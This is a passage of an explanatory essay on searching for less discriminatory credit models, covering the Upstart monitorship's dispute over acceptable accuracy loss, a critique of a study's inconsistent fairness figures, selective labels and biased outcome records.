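For decades few people looked for less discriminatory alternatives, partly because there were no clear guidelines or standard methods for doing so (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024). *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study with 35 participants, is the first empirical account of this work. It found that financial institutions do more to prevent discrimination than firms in most other fields, but that their methods of searching for alternatives still vary widely.

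Many models can be equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals and groups, which is called model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every algorithm with a disparate impact therefore has a less discriminatory alternative, and that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find it.

Gillis and colleagues treat the search for a less discriminatory model as an optimisation problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. They look for a linear classifier that reduces the disparity while keeping the false positive and false negative rates within set limits. Their mixed-integer program can treat each decision as exactly 0 or 1, so it needs no smooth proxy for the disparity. The program either finds such a classifier or proves that none exists. The proof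 covers only linear classifiers on the given dataset, so a tree or a neural network might still offer an alternative.

Success on one dataset is also weak evidence about future applicants. Laufer and colleagues prove that if no two applicants are identical, some rule is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another. The rule can memorise who repaid in the lender's old data, then accept everyone in the newer data. A plaintiff could therefore produce a rule that outperforms almost any model on these datasets. Developers normally guard against memorisation by testing on data kept out of training, but by the time a case reaches court, both sides may have seen all the available data.

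Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should use a standard of reasonableness to judge how an alternative is likely to perform in future. An alternative much more complicated than the lender's model deserves suspicion because it is more likely to have memorised its data. This is a sensible safeguard, but it gives courts considerable discretion, and complexity does not reliably predict how well some modern models generalise. Testing on new outcomes, where they become available, would provide stronger evidence.

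Laufer and colleagues also find, using only the groups' sizes and base rates, that classifiers with less disparity exist in most reasonable settings. But some of these classifiers may be impossible to build from the available features, as with the confusion-matrix frontiers. For the blind lender, the base rates would allow 72.5% accuracy with no demographic parity gap, yet no rule using only an applicant's tier achieves 72.5% with a gap below 0.30. Finding the least discriminatory model is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The researchers nevertheless find that generating random variants of a model sometimes reduces disparity on new data, in some cases with no loss of performance. A lender's search can therefore be useful even if it doesn't find the least discriminatory model.

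### How much loss is acceptable: Upstart

Upstart is an online lending platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans funded by banks and investors. The model's inputs include data on borrowers' education. In 2020 the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that these data could disadvantage communities of colour. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to the model and its data.

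The monitor searched for alternative models whenever a group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 and the disparity was statistically significant. Both conditions held for Black applicants. The monitor tried many combinations of input variables and training settings, and compared each new model with the existing one on disparity and prediction error. Upstart's error measure is confidential, but it reflects both defaults and early repayments, and lower values are better.

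Two alternatives stood out. The table compares them with the existing model.

| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models improved the ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants, and Model 4 raised every tested group's ratio to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more in fees because more people would have taken loans. The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, but the monitor doubted this because the model overpredicted default.

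To decide whether the extra error was acceptable, the monitor used five-fold cross-validation to measure the uncertainty in the existing model's performance. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor presumed that an alternative within 10 points would serve Upstart's needs as well as the existing model, since Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty. Model 2 was within that range, but Model 4 was not. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its system before the analysis was complete.

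Upstart rejected this standard and compared the two models directly on the same data. Suppose the existing model's errors on five test sets are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The existing model's average is 500, with a standard error of 7, so the alternative's average of 505 is within the monitor's range. But Upstart's direct comparison would detect that the alternative is 5 points worse on every test set.

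Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart and the monitor never agreed. Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search for fairer models. It argued that it depends on investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that an existing model is optimised for the chosen error measure, so a fairer one will usually perform at least slightly worse on it. If lenders insist on equal performance, they will rarely adopt an alternative, however thorough the search.

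Upstart has the better statistical argument, because the direct comparison is more precise and the monitor's range depends on how much testing the lender does. With 15 test results instead of five, the monitor calculated a standard error closer to 5 points, and Model 2 only just passes. Repeating the five-fold cross-validation ten times would reduce the standard error to about 3 points by the usual formula, and Model 2 would fail, although its effect on borrowers and profits would be the same.

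The monitor is right, however, that a real difference can be too small to matter, and a test for whether a difference exists does not show how important it is. A limit on the acceptable loss of accuracy, set in advance and tied to money or defaults, would address this. Some institutions use a fixed limit, such as a 5% fall in a standard accuracy statistic. Upstart typically required an improvement of at least one point before it replaced a model, so it also treated some differences as too small to justify a change.

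The monitor offered some evidence that the loss would shrink in practice. In a simplified experiment, an alternative had 8.9 points more error than its baseline on loans from the training period but only 0.4 points more on loans from the following quarter. It did better than the baseline on two of the five parts of the later data. But one quarter is a short test, and the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove.

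### A study of 20,000 loan applications

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) gives an example of how the reference model changes the apparent loss. The study used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2%. The lender did not record ethnicity, so the study used surnames and postcodes to estimate which applicants belonged to a disadvantaged group, about 23% of the total.

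Alcarva trained a logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Each then received a different fairness treatment:

- Reweighing gave the training cases for the logistic regression different weights, to balance outcomes between groups.
- Adversarial debiasing applied adversarial training to the boosted trees.
- Reject-option adjustment changed the neural network's decisions about applicants near the threshold.

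The table gives the adverse impact ratios before and after treatment, and compares each treated model's AUC with those of three reference models. Differences are in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

| Treatment | AUC | Ratio | Against its own base model | Against logistic regression (0.734) | Against the neural network (0.792) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | 0.734 to 0.723 | 0.67 to 0.85 | −1.1 | −1.1 | −6.9 |
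| Adversarial debiasing | 0.783 to 0.765 | 0.61 to 0.84 | −1.8 | +3.1 | −2.7 |
| Reject option | 0.792 to 0.774 | 0.58 to 0.81 | −1.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |

Reweighing lowers AUC the least relative to its own base model, but the reweighed model has the lowest final AUC. The debiased trees score 4.2 points higher at almost the same ratio. The study cannot show which treatment is best because it never applies two of them to the same model. For example, reweighing the boosted trees might have lowered their AUC less than debiasing them did.

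Alcarva concludes that the trade-off is weaker than often assumed. On these figures, a lender using logistic regression could improve both the AUC and the ratio by switching to the debiased trees, while a lender using the neural network would lose 2.7 points. The legal test compares each alternative with the lender's current model, so it exposes a lender with a weak model to more claims than one with an accurate model, even if the accurate model has the larger disparity.

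The test set had only about 600 defaults, so each AUC has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. The differences between models are more precise because every model was tested on the same people, but the results table doesn't include margins of error for them. The logistic regression's accuracy is 78.5%, lower than the 84.8% from predicting that everyone will repay. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, is 0.162, worse than the 0.129 from giving every applicant the same 15.2% chance of default.

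The published ratios are unreliable because the approval rates contradict each other. Alcarva reports that the logistic regression approved 17.1% of applicants outside the disadvantaged group, but 69.3% of the applicants in that same group who would repay. Given the overall default rate of 15.2%, at least 80% of the group must be creditworthy, so the model must have approved at least 55% of the group, not 17.1%. The coefficient table also lists group membership as an input, although Alcarva writes that the model did not use it. In the United States, using group membership in a deployed model would raise a claim of disparate treatment. The study illustrates the problem of reference models well, but it is weak evidence that lenders can reduce disparities with little loss of accuracy.

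### Repayment known only for approved applicants

Even a careful comparison of models can miss the rejected applicants, whose outcomes nobody observed. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a new model makes the same decisions as the most accurate rule in the two-group example, except that it also accepts B's middle tier. Outcomes are known only for the 100 people whom the old rule accepted, and both models are 74% accurate on them. These scores would be the same whether 30% or 60% of the middle tier would repay, yet the new model is worse for the lender in the first case and better in the second.

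Upstart's model had the same limitation because its training data included only approved applicants who had taken the loan. If an earlier version had wrongly judged some people too risky, later versions had no repayments from them to correct the mistake. The monitor's estimates of lost profit also left out rejected applicants who would have repaid, so the estimates could be too high.

Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Ensuring fairness in credit scoring* (2025) warns that this can amplify past discrimination if the estimate assumes that rejected people are riskier. The lender could get better evidence by offering loans to 40 randomly chosen people like those in B's middle tier. That would usually be enough to tell a repayment rate of 30% from one of 60%, although about 28 of the loans would default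 if the true rate were 30%. The lender has to weigh those losses, and the harm to borrowers who default, against continuing to reject people who may be good customers.

### When the labels carry past bias

Recorded outcomes can mislead too. Suppose 60% of B's middle tier repay, but the records wrongly list half of those who repay as defaulters. The lender then sees the same 30% repayment rate as before. The table compares two rules using both the recorded and the true outcomes.

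| Rule | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy on recorded outcomes | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject B's middle tier | 0.60 | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Accept B's middle tier | 0.30 | 69.5% | 74.0% |

The fairer rule appears six points less accurate but is actually three points more accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) studied this effect in *Unlocking Fairness*. They object that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to build fair models, then treat those labels as the truth when measuring accuracy. In controlled experiments, they varied how biased the labels and the selection of training cases were, and compared the models' predictions with unbiased labels. The conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared, and in some conditions the two improved together.

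They also tested a semi-supervised method, which learns from both labelled and unlabelled cases. A fairness requirement concerns a model's predictions, so developers can apply it to people with no recorded outcome. Doing so improved both fairness and accuracy, and avoided some of the harm that unrepresentative training data did to other methods. But if the groups' true outcomes differ as much as the recorded ones, enforcing equal acceptance rates will still lower accuracy.

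Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) reach a related result mathematically in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* They treat classification as a choice between two hypotheses, that a person is positive or negative, and use Chernoff information to measure how well the features separate the two. If the features separate them less well in one group, equal opportunity can require a less accurate classifier on the given data. They also prove that there are always ideal distributions on which a classifier can be both fair and as accurate as possible, so the same classifier can show a trade-off on the biased data but not on the ideal data.

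This proof shows that such distributions exist, but it is no evidence that they describe the actual applicants. More practically, Dutta and colleagues derive conditions under which collecting additional features for the disadvantaged group improves the separation and reduces the trade-off in reality. A lender might, for example, collect rent payment records from people with short credit histories.

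The main objection to both papers is that unbiased labels are rarely available. Wick and colleagues could check their results against unbiased labels because they controlled the bias, and Defrance and colleagues could because their student data happened to include such labels. A lender has only its own records, and even an accurate record of default can reflect how borrowers were treated, since a borrower charged a higher interest rate has larger payments, which are harder to make.

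A lender can calculate how biased its records would have to be to change its decision. In the example, accepting B's middle tier is more accurate than rejecting it if more than half of that tier would really repay. The recorded rate is 30%, so the records would have to be wrong about more than 40% of the people who repaid. An audit of a sample of past loans could show whether errors on that scale are plausible.
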